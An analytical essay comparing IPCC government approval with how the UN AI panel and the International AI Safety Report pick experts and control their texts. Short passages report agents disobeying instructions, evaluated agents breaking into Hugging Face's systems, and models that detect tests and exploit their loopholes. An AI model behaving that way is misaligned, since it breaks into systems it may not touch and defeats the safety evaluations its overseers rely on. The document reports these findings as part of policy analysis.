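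The co-chairs' reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text. It argued that the summary was therefore still scientifically credible, even if scientists would have liked a broader consensus. In *Science* that July, Edenhofer likewise argued that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the report.

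The co-chairs' argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments rewrote the science. In a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins himself stressed that governments had only deleted text from the section and added none. But the argument does not deal with the missing findings, and a summary that omits findings can give a minister a poor idea of what the report found even if every sentence is accurate. The authors' agreement is weak evidence that they thought the section adequate, because at one in the morning they probably had to choose between a short section and none at all.

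Victor's complaint was broader than Stavins's. In the same issue of *Science*, he and his colleagues published the deleted material and warned that a few countries could block findings that many scientists, after years of work and review, had agreed were robust. He did not think the IPCC could avoid this by keeping to less political subjects, because its conclusions could not be separated from policy.

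Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the mitigation report replied that the IPCC should keep approval because it distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical reports. In the abstract of their article, *Political implications of data presentation*, they warned that insulating the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. They favoured more contact between scientists and policymakers while future reports are being prepared. National Geographic (2014) reported that Victor found this "overly optimistic" and doubted that earlier conversations would have helped. Almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had given any sign of the fight in Berlin.

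Governments had given some warning, though. In their comments on the final draft, Hughes found one complaint that broad groupings such as "developed" and "developing" were no use to policymakers. China wrote that the draft neglected historical emissions and emissions per person. Governments had also argued about country categories when they approved the outline several years earlier. Dubash and his colleagues therefore have a point, since the authors could have discussed the charts with the most concerned governments well before the final week. Victor may still be right that no conversation would have produced agreement. Better evidence might not have helped either. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, a study of the AR5 and AR6 approvals, sets out to test whether highly certain science can increase conflict between countries with opposed positions, because they then fight over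 what it implies for each of them.

### Which governments can use the approval session?

Hughes sees some of what authors call interference as a legitimate challenge. A large share of the people who draft the summaries come from a few rich countries, and approval lets governments in the Global South contest how those authors framed the problem.

The best example comes from Working Group III's report for the second assessment, in the mid-1990s. It included estimates of the "statistical value" of a human life, which economists often calculate from what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Because richer people can pay more, the method put a higher value on lives in rich countries. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session to finish the summary. These countries were objecting to an ethical judgement that the method had expressed as a number,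 and other economists reviewing the report might well have accepted it.

Developing countries also got material added to the Berlin summary. Some wanted it to acknowledge the right to development and the need to end poverty. After three days in a contact group, governments agreed on a paragraph that made sustainable development and equity a basis for assessing climate policies.

Hughes's argument fits the dispute over income groups less well, because the South was divided. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, both rich oil and gas exporters, opposed using the groups. Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico voiced concern about the deletions, as did the United States and several European governments. Madagascar is one of the world's poorest countries, and the deleted charts would have shown how little such countries emit. The approval process let some southern governments remove a framing they disliked, even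 though other southern governments might have benefited from it.

Most governments are also too poorly staffed to make full use of the session. On average, 111 governments have attended the approval of each Synthesis Report. Of the 177 that came at least once, 104 typically sent a single delegate. One person can't sit in the hall and two contact groups at once, or stay alert through several nights of argument. The talks also continue in English after the interpreters go home.

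Governments also differ in how well they can prepare. A delegate who wants to change a sentence needs an argument from the report or the IPCC's rules, and each full report is more than 1,000 pages long. Well-resourced governments ask several ministries and outside experts to read the drafts beforehand. Only 19 developing countries and economies in transition replied to an IPCC survey, and about six of them (32 per cent) had not reviewed any part of the third or fourth assessment, compared with 12.5 per cent of developed countries. Hughes suspects that the true figure for the first group is much higher.

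Hughes used the Bulletin's reports on the three working group approvals in AR6 to count how often each government spoke. About 30 governments did most of the talking. The European Union and its members made 24 per cent of the interventions, India 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia 11 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. India and Saudi Arabia together spoke slightly more often than the EU and its members. The counts don't measure whether governments got what they wanted, but they suggest that a few southern governments have a large say in approval and most have very little.

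A small country can sometimes make up for having few staff. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6 per cent of the interventions, twice China's share, and often spoke in support of the authors. Three of the four people Saint Kitts and Nevis sent to the AR6 Synthesis Report session came from Climate Analytics, a research institute. Small island states also coordinate their positions, so a delegate in one room can speak for a neighbour who is in another. India has sent fewer than three delegates on average to Synthesis Report sessions and Japan about 15, yet India spoke far more often than Japan in the AR6 working group approvals. Once a delegation has enough people to cover the meetings, experience and a clear national interest seem to matter at least as much as its size.

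### Later disputes

Governments can weaken a text by adding to it, as the approval of AR6's mitigation summary in 2022 shows. They met online for two weeks, and Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to insert the word "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions. Fossil fuel use is unabated when most of the carbon dioxide it produces is not captured. A sentence about reducing unabated fossil fuel use therefore leaves room to keep burning coal, oil and gas with carbon capture. The authors could hardly reject the word as false, since many of their pathways included some carbon capture, but it changed the emphasis of the advice in a way that suited Saudi Arabia as an oil exporter.

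That summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during the session, becoming the longest the IPCC had produced. Hughes suggests that some governments may have wanted to make it harder for the findings to spread. This is possible, but length is weak evidence of intent, because governments also add text to clarify a point or include a finding they care about. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes a study by four researchers at the Carnegie Institution for Science, who found that approval often made summaries somewhat longer but clearer. One of them, Chris Field, called the process "a little jewel", but he had a stake in it, having co-chaired Working Group II for AR5 and run approval sessions himself.

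Governments are already fighting over AR7, long before there is a summary to approve. In an article for Aberystwyth University (2024), Hughes attributed the divisions at the start of the cycle to the IPCC's success in making its reports matter to climate politics. The deadlock over the timetable, which governments had still not resolved in December 2026, fits this explanation. A government that expects an unwelcome summary has less need to fight over its wording if the report comes out after the UN review it was meant to inform.

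### Is approval worth the cost?

Even Stavins saw advantages in approval. It forces governments to pay attention to the reports and gives the IPCC political credibility it would probably not have otherwise. The world's governments have unanimously agreed through this process that climate change is real, that people are causing it and that it poses significant threats. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck agrees with Hughes that taking part gives governments a stake in the text. A minister who wants to dismiss the findings has to explain why the ministry's own officials agreed to them.

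That stake has limits. Two months after governments approved the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the annual UN climate conference "welcome" it. Having approved the report, they could not credibly claim to have played no part in it, but they still would not endorse it where that might have affected negotiations.

Government approval does much more harm in some subjects than in others. For most of the physical science, it takes some time, lengthens the document and occasionally weakens an adjective. That seems acceptable in return for agreement among nearly all the world's governments. The harm is much greater for research on which countries are responsible for emissions and which agreements work, because delegates are judging evidence about their own governments. Those are also the questions on which a minister might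 most need independent advice.

Keeping climate negotiators out of the approval sessions would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would hurt poorer countries most. At the Berlin meeting, the IPCC's conflict of interest committee made a similar proposal, advising that elected Bureau members should not take part in negotiations that use IPCC findings. Some delegations objected that developing countries have too few experts to fill both roles with different people. The same problem would arise with delegates, many of whom are their country's only representative.

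A simpler safeguard would be to keep a reference in the summary to the relevant part of the full report whenever governments delete a finding. Governments would not have to endorse the finding, and readers would know where to find it. This would need a change in the rules, since governments at the Berlin meeting were unwilling to keep even two such references.

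## How do the new AI panels choose their experts?

Governments have more say over who takes part in the two international bodies that assess AI than over the text, which government delegates don't have to approve line by line. Anyone could apply to join the UN AI panel. The Secretary-General then put together a list of 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on it. For the International AI Safety Report, the British government picked the chair, and the chair picks the writers. Other governments name advisers, whom the chair can overrule.

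### Who could apply to the UN AI panel

The UN panel began as a proposal from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Governments accepted the idea in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, but took almost another year to settle the details. The UN General Assembly set these out in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

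The panel's task is much like the IPCC's. Its members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and their findings should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They must produce one summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They cannot cover military uses of AI. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups at which the panel presents its report.

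Guterres had to find the members through an open call with published criteria. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an online form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. It sought experts in AI itself, in its uses in fields such as medicine and farming, and in its effects on society, law and the economy. Applicants did not need a nomination from their government or anyone else, whereas the IPCC does not accept applications from individuals.

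Governments could also nominate people, and Guterres had to give their nominations "due consideration", which the resolution does not define. The UN would consider only people who had sent in the form and CV, so a government's nominee had to apply like everyone else. It is unclear how much a government's backing then helped. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts, while rich countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. "Due consideration" looks like a compromise between the two positions.

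The resolution also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and it bars UN employees. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the UN does not pay them.

The limit on nationality is far stricter than anything in the IPCC's rules, which allowed British institutions to supply 59 of AR7's authors. China and the United States can have at most four of the 40 places between them, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. The limit does less to spread members across the countries where they work, because it applies only to their nationality. A separate limit allows each university or company at most two members, so 40 people of 20 nationalities could in principle all work in the United States if they had at least 20 employers.

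### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications; UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres made the final choice. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that he submitted the list on 4 February 2026. The panel had formally existed since August 2025 but had no members until 2026.

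The UN panel accepted roughly one applicant in 65, while the IPCC accepted about one nominee in six for AR7. These rates don't show how the two bodies' standards compare, because anyone with an internet connection could apply to the UN panel, whereas Focal Points and observer organisations had already filtered the IPCC's nominees.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, reviewers first assessed all the candidates' expertise. The UN then identified the 40 by weighing expertise alongside a range of disciplines, a balance of regions and genders, the inclusion of developing countries, and governments' nominations. At least one IPCC working group has used a similar order. But an IPCC Bureau has hundreds of places to fill, so it can put a specialist from an over-represented country in one chapter and make up for it in another. The UN had 40 places for the whole subject, from chip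 supply chains to children's rights, so it had much less room to correct an imbalance.

The 19 women and 21 men chosen for the UN Scientific Panel on AI come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 have one.

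The FAQ does not explain how the reviewers weighed the criteria or chose between strong applicants. An Associated Press report in the Inquirer quoted an American delegate's complaint about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. The United States had other reasons for disliking the panel, but this complaint is reasonable, and the InterAcademy Council heard similar ones about the IPCC in 2010. IPCC Bureaux must now at least report to governments on how they ran the selection, but Resolution 79/325 requires no such report from the Secretary-General.

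### The General Assembly's vote

The Assembly considered the list on 12 February 2026, eight days after receiving it. It had just appointed two people to a UN inspection body without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

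The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, and the United States had not asked for a vote when the Assembly created it less than six months earlier. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the appointments and the diligence of the selection.

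Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one expert, whom Russia had nominated. The delegate alleged that the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could register its concern only by abstaining on the whole panel.

Governments formally have more power over the UN panel's membership than over the IPCC's, because the Assembly could have refused to appoint anyone on the list. But Guterres and the three UN bodies had already chosen the individuals, much as an IPCC Bureau does before governments see the names, and governments that wanted a panel had little choice except to accept the one proposed.

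Governments may have more influence over what happens next. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution has no provision for staggering or renewing them, so the UN could lose every experienced member on the same day. In 2027, when the members still have more than a year left to serve, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. This gives the panel some reason to avoid antagonising governments, even though none of them can edit its reports.

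### Conflicts of interest and money

The resolution requires every candidate to disclose, at nomination, any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must continue to do so. Some members of the IPCC's Bureau want to collect disclosure forms at nomination too, but others call this impractical. The UN's experience with 2,600 candidates should be useful to both sides.

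The resolution has no provisions for what happens after somebody discloses an interest, which is also the part of the IPCC's policy that has caused the most trouble. It creates no committee to examine the declarations, sets no rule on when a member should stay out of a discussion, and doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that practices vary among other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have a committee like the IPCC's and to publish every member's declaration.

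They don't oppose the idea of a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the advisory body that proposed it. They argue that without the missing declarations, readers cannot check whether anyone has captured the panel. They also stress that the missing declarations are not evidence that anyone has.

Funding raises a similar problem. The resolution provides for secretariat support only "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, which it says should be public. The *Preliminary Report* thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose private wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues note that the report doesn't give the amounts or any conditions attached to them. In September 2026, Nafeez Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* reported that the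 panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Publishing the amounts and a set of declarations would have let the panel disclose such ties before a journalist did, though it would not have prevented them.

Members have one formal protection against pressure. As UN "experts on mission", they have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

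### A panel that writes its own rules

The IPCC's member governments decide its procedures, down to how many review editors a chapter should have. Resolution 79/325 leaves nearly all such matters open, so the AI panel has to write its own rules. The resolution allows the panel to form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but doesn't specify how members should select evidence, who should review a draft, or what to do when members disagree. Oweke attributes these gaps to political expediency, arguing that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles.

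The job falls mainly to the panel's leaders. The members elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a richer one. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The IPCC pairs its co-chairs in the same way, but governments elect them.

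This independence lets the panel's 40 members change how they handle drafts at their next meeting, whereas the IPCC's review of its own rules has been pending since 2020. The drawback is that the members are writing the rules meant to restrain them. At the appointment vote, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. When the first report came out in July, Tucker and colleagues complained that it still did not explain how the panel decides what to include when there is no consensus.

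According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to handle the panel's administration and logistics but stay out of the substance, partly because UN agencies compete for money and mandates in this field. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU, UNESCO and elsewhere. The office, ITU and UNESCO also screened the candidates for the panel.

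According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The *Preliminary Report* describes one safeguard. Three people from the United Nations University who helped with drafting and editing answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. But the report also lists nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, most from agencies with their own AI programmes. Their presence doesn't show that they influenced the findings, but it makes a written description of their role more necessary. Tucker and colleagues have called for a clear barrier between the secretariat and the science.

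### The panel's first report

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It had been working for less than four months and had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for Geneva, but the panel called this one preliminary and promised the first comprehensive report for 2027 in a press release (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The comprehensive report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York that May, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

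The main text is about 35 pages long. It opens with eight general findings and then goes through seven subjects:

- AI science and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic effects;
- security, infrastructure and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management and governance.

The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. It was particularly concerned about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It cited a study finding that the length of software tasks agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. It also concluded that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of agents disobeying them was accumulating.

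The report discusses benefits and inequality at length. It mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and has over 3 million users in research. More than a billion people talk to an AI system each week, but the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel calls their position an "evidence dilemma" because by the time the evidence is good enough to justify a decision, it may be too late to make it.

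The panel also acknowledged that it had found little evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary codes for AI work, and too little standardised reporting to measure AI's full environmental impact. Its mandate excludes risks from chemical and biological technologies where these concern the military, so it left them out.

The report shows some signs of haste. It lists 386 references, several of them more than once. In its disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" should presumably be "unanimous". No member has to endorse every point, which is sensible for 40 people from different fields, but readers can't tell which findings some members doubted. Tucker and colleagues consider this a serious failing, because the panel describes its own job as documenting both consensus and disagreement. A first attempt written in under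 four months deserves some allowance. The criticism will be harder to answer if the 2027 report has the same disclaimer and still doesn't identify the disputes.

The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September, while world leaders were meeting in New York. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the brief, which the panel released as an "advance unedited version". That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That makes a brief a little awkward as the format for one of the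 most contentious questions in the field.

The members have considerable freedom over their subjects. They chose the topic of the brief themselves and plan more briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance works. But the *Preliminary Report* also states that the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments set such tasks, they will gain some influence over the panel's agenda but not over its conclusions.

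### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and gives one person much more power. Governments announced it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. He has also led the UN panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice does not mention an election or any other candidates.

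Britain published the rules on 1 February 2024, and according to a UK government press release, organisations such as the IPCC inspired them. The rules most resemble the IPCC's in their principles, which say that reports should cover the published evidence objectively, acknowledge where experts disagree and make no policy recommendations. But they divide power very differently. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the rules, gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

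The chair appoints the writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" and a group of senior advisers to support them. The secretariat suggests names and handles recruitment. The rules require the names of contributors to be public and call for transparency about their interests. They do not provide for an open call, set targets for region or gender, or limit how many writers may come from one country or employer. The IPCC's aims for its author teams are loose, but more specific than these rules. The rules don't mention pay.

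Governments take part through a separate Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. By July 2025 it had places for 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some nominees hold government posts and others are academics. The UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* shows that Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, while Brazil nominated André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo. Australia had yet to name a replacement. The countries are those that Britain invited to Bletchley Park, so more than 160 UN members have no adviser of their own.

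The advisers meet at least twice while a report is being written and comment on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides and then shows the advisers a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Unlike governments at an IPCC approval session, advisers to the Safety Report cannot remove a finding.

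The advisers are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries. This may win the report some of the government support that Hughes attributes to the IPCC's approval sessions, with much less effort. But the commitment is weaker, because a minister can disown an adviser's comments more easily than a text that the ministry's delegates approved.

An interim report appeared in May 2024, and the first full report, with contributions from 100 experts, followed in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states in its abstract that these experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content, although the rules give the chair the last word. Both can be true if Bengio, the chair, never had to overrule the others, but in a dispute the rules would decide. Britain wrote the rules for the first report and asked for a review before any later one. The second full report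 appeared in 2026.

The Safety Report also depends on Britain for its staff. The UK government (2025) said that the UK AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat and that Britain would keep providing one until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home. Hughes's concern about the IPCC's technical support units applies here too, because when a secretariat suggests writers, it tends to suggest people it knows. The UN at least found its panel's members through an open call, although it did not explain its choices. The Safety Report's writers got their places through Bengio, a chair whom one government chose, so much of the report's legitimacy depends on how far other governments trust him.

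The table compares the rules of the two AI bodies with the IPCC's.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Governments, observer organisations and Bureaux nominate authors | Individuals apply; governments may also nominate | Governments nominate advisers; the rules provide no nominations for writers |
| Selection | Each working group's Bureau, which governments elect | The Secretary-General recommends a list; the General Assembly appoints | Britain chose the chair; the chair appoints the writers |
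| Size | 664 authors and review editors for AR7 | 40 members | 100 contributors to the 2025 report |
| Pay | None | None | Not stated in the rules |
| Cycle | Five to eight years for a full set of reports | One report a year, plus briefs | Full reports in 2025 and 2026, after an interim one in 2024 |
| Control of the text | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | The members; neither governments nor the UN approve it | The chair has the final say; advisers can record dissent |

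## Does one discipline, region or industry dominate the AI panels?

Computer scientists hold about 31 of the 40 places on the UN AI panel, a larger share than economists had among the people who led the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions. No region dominates the panel by nationality, but almost two thirds of its members work in rich countries, as do nearly all of the International AI Safety Report's writers. Technology companies employ only a handful of the UN panel's members, but these members matter more than their number suggests because some work for firms whose products the panel assesses.

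### Where the UN panel's members come from and where they work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives each member's nationality and a biography of a few lines. The counts below place each member's work in the country of the main post listed in that biography. The Global South means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Pacific islands, and Asia apart from Japan, as in Carbon Brief's count of AR7 authors. Türkiye counts as part of Asia and Russia as part of Europe.

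Six of the biographies don't make clear where the person works. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) used other public information to identify where all 40 people work, and his country totals fill the gaps.

| Region | By nationality | By workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia apart from Japan | 11 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| **Global South** | **23 (58%)** | **14 (35%)** |
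| Europe | 12 | 13 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 11 |
| Japan and Australia | 2 | 2 |
| **Global North** | **17 (43%)** | **26 (65%)** |

About half of AR7's authors are citizens of southern countries, and 42 per cent work in one. The UN panel therefore has a larger southern share than the IPCC by nationality but a smaller one by workplace. The differences are not large, since each panel member accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Maria Ressa, the co-chair, co-founded a news site in the Philippines and teaches at Columbia University, and Kherroubi Garcia appears to count her as working in the United States. Counting her in Manila would raise the southern share by workplace to 38 per cent. The definition of the South makes a bigger difference, since counting Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as northern would leave 19 southern members by nationality and 10 by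 workplace.

The gap between 23 and 14 comes from nine people who are nationals of southern countries but work in the North. Five of them are African, including Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, who teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji of Nigeria, who teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada. No northern nationals on the panel work in the South. The cap of two members per nationality has had a limited effect on American institutions for the same reason. The panel has two Americans, but nine members work in the United States.

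Kherroubi Garcia thinks this shows how much power the North has over which technologies spread. But he doesn't think the moves themselves are bad, because people who emigrate keep their knowledge of home and gain experience of somewhere else. Some also keep working in both places. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. He probably knows more about AI in west Africa than most northern colleagues do. But his post in Luxembourg doesn't give universities in Burkina Faso the staff and computers they would need to assess AI for themselves.

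It is harder to establish where members trained. Only six of the 40 members' biographies name a university where the member studied (three in the United States, two in Britain and one in China), which is too few to support any conclusion. An opinion article, Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, asserts that most members studied at elite universities in North America and Europe. This is plausible, given where they work, but the article gives no figures. It also claims that more than two thirds of members come from the North or hold a second, northern nationality. Since 17 members are northern by the UN's list, at least ten of the other 23 would need a second, northern nationality for this to be true, and the article does not name any. Settling the matter would take full CVs, like those Corbera and colleagues collected for the IPCC's mitigation authors.

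The panel does well on gender. Its 19 women make up 48 per cent of members, slightly more than the 46 per cent in AR7.

### Who writes the Safety Report

The Safety Report draws its writers from far fewer places. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 33 writers besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. It gives their employers but not their nationality, gender or training, so they can only be counted by employer, here according to the country of its headquarters. Eleven work for American organisations, 11 for British ones, two each for Canadian, French and German ones, and one each for Dutch and Chinese ones. Two others are independent, and one has an employer that is hard to place.

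Only one of the 30 writers with a clear location, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for an organisation based in the Global South. Governments also nominate advisers, and 16 of the 29 countries listed for them are in the Global South. So a mostly Anglo-American team writes the drafts, and people from many countries comment on them.

Fourteen of the writers work at universities and twelve at think tanks and small research groups, many of which specialise in the risks of advanced AI. The organisers needed people who know that subject, and most of the groups that study it are in Britain and the United States. The British secretariat, which helped suggest names, may also have favoured groups it already knew. Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the draft each employ one of its writers. A writer's colleagues can still catch errors, but they are less likely to challenge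 assumptions they share with the writer.

### Are computer scientists the economists of AI?

Sorting the UN panel by discipline takes more judgement than sorting it by region. A simple rule is to count members as computer scientists if their biography places them in computing, AI, data science or a related branch of engineering, unless they are better known for another field. By that rule, 31 of the 40 members, or 78 per cent, are computer scientists. The other nine are two physicists and one person each from philosophy, medicine, journalism, economics, law, environmental science and the study of children's lives online. Kherroubi Garcia lists eight people from outside computing and engineering. His list includes no economist, perhaps because Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, now runs AI products. Reclassifying such borderline cases would change the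 number of computer scientists by two or three at most.

In Working Group III's 2014 report, nearly two thirds of the coordinating lead authors were economists, as were 17 of the 44 people at the centre of its network. By this measure, computer scientists dominate the UN's AI panel more than economists dominated the working group. The imbalance also matters more on the AI panel, because it has no further layer of authors beyond its 40 members, whereas each coordinating lead author leads a team that can include other disciplines.

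Some of this is reasonable. Physical scientists write most of Working Group I's report, and nobody complains because the subject is physics. Similarly, the science of AI, one of the UN panel's seven subjects, calls for computer scientists. Computing is also central to security and the reliability of AI systems. But the panel must also assess jobs, human rights, democracy, culture, child safety, education and the quality of regulation, and expertise in neural networks doesn't qualify someone to do that.

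Several fields are thin or missing:

- **Economics.** Teo is the only member with a background in economics, and the biographies mention no labour economist.
- **Law.** Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance at the Russian bank Sberbank, appears to be the only lawyer.
- **Sociology and political science.** No biography mentions either.
- **Human rights.** Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online and Ressa campaigns for press freedom, but no biography describes a human rights lawyer.

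This could matter, for example, when a panel assesses AI's effect on the labour market. The UN Scientific Panel on AI argues that technology can create new jobs, citing a figure that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 did not exist in 1945. Labour economists disagree about whether the same will happen with a technology that can do much of people's thinking for them. A panel with several labour economists would probably have argued harder about how far the historical figure applies.

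Labels can mislead in the other direction, because many of the computer scientists work on social questions. Aleksandra Korolova studies AI's effects on society and has a joint post in public affairs. Vukosi Marivate runs a group on data science for social impact, and Hoda Heidari has a joint appointment in "societal computing". They may know the social research on AI better than a sociologist who has never studied AI. But they are less likely to know the older research on factories, courts or broadcasting, where Victor thought the IPCC would find its most useful social science.

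The panel can get outside help in fields its members lack, but if UN staff provide it, the panel depends more on the institution it is supposed to be independent of. Two of the nine rapporteurs who assisted with the first report came from the UN's human rights office. Consulting university researchers would avoid this problem. Bengio told governments in June 2026 that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and other interested groups, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

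The Safety Report's list doesn't give disciplines, so no equivalent count is possible. The report's 24 senior advisers include prominent social scientists, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. But the advisers only comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments.

### Specialists in advanced AI or experts on present harms?

One argument for putting more technical specialists on these panels is that it has become hard to tell what an AI system can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A reassuring result from a developer's safety test may therefore be wrong. Somebody who has built and tested large models is more likely to spot this than a lawyer or a sociologist. Most governments have few such people, so they need a panel that includes them.

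Having 31 computer scientists doesn't guarantee that expertise, because computing is a broad field. Carlos Coello Coello, for example, designs optimisation algorithms inspired by biology, and Vipin Kumar uses AI for scientific discovery. Only five of the 40 biographies mention AI safety, large language models, or frontier, generative or agentic AI. The true number of specialists is higher, because the biographies are very short and even Bengio's omits his work on safety. Still, people who want the panel to concentrate on the most advanced systems could find its membership almost as frustrating as sociologists would.

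People who want more expertise on present harms argue that AI is already hurting people, and that its developers are poorly placed to see how. The panel's own report describes sexual deepfakes, which mostly harm women and children, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced what users already believed. Judging how common such harms are and what reduces them requires knowing about victims, families, police and courts. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) add in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that civil society groups draw attention to AI's effects on marginalised people.

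Some would go further and include people who have suffered the harms. In the June meeting, Ressa told governments that she spoke "as a victim" as well as a member, having once received an average of 90 hate messages an hour. A panel can learn from personal experience which questions researchers have neglected, but not how widespread a problem is, so such experience is probably more useful for choosing subjects than for weighing evidence.

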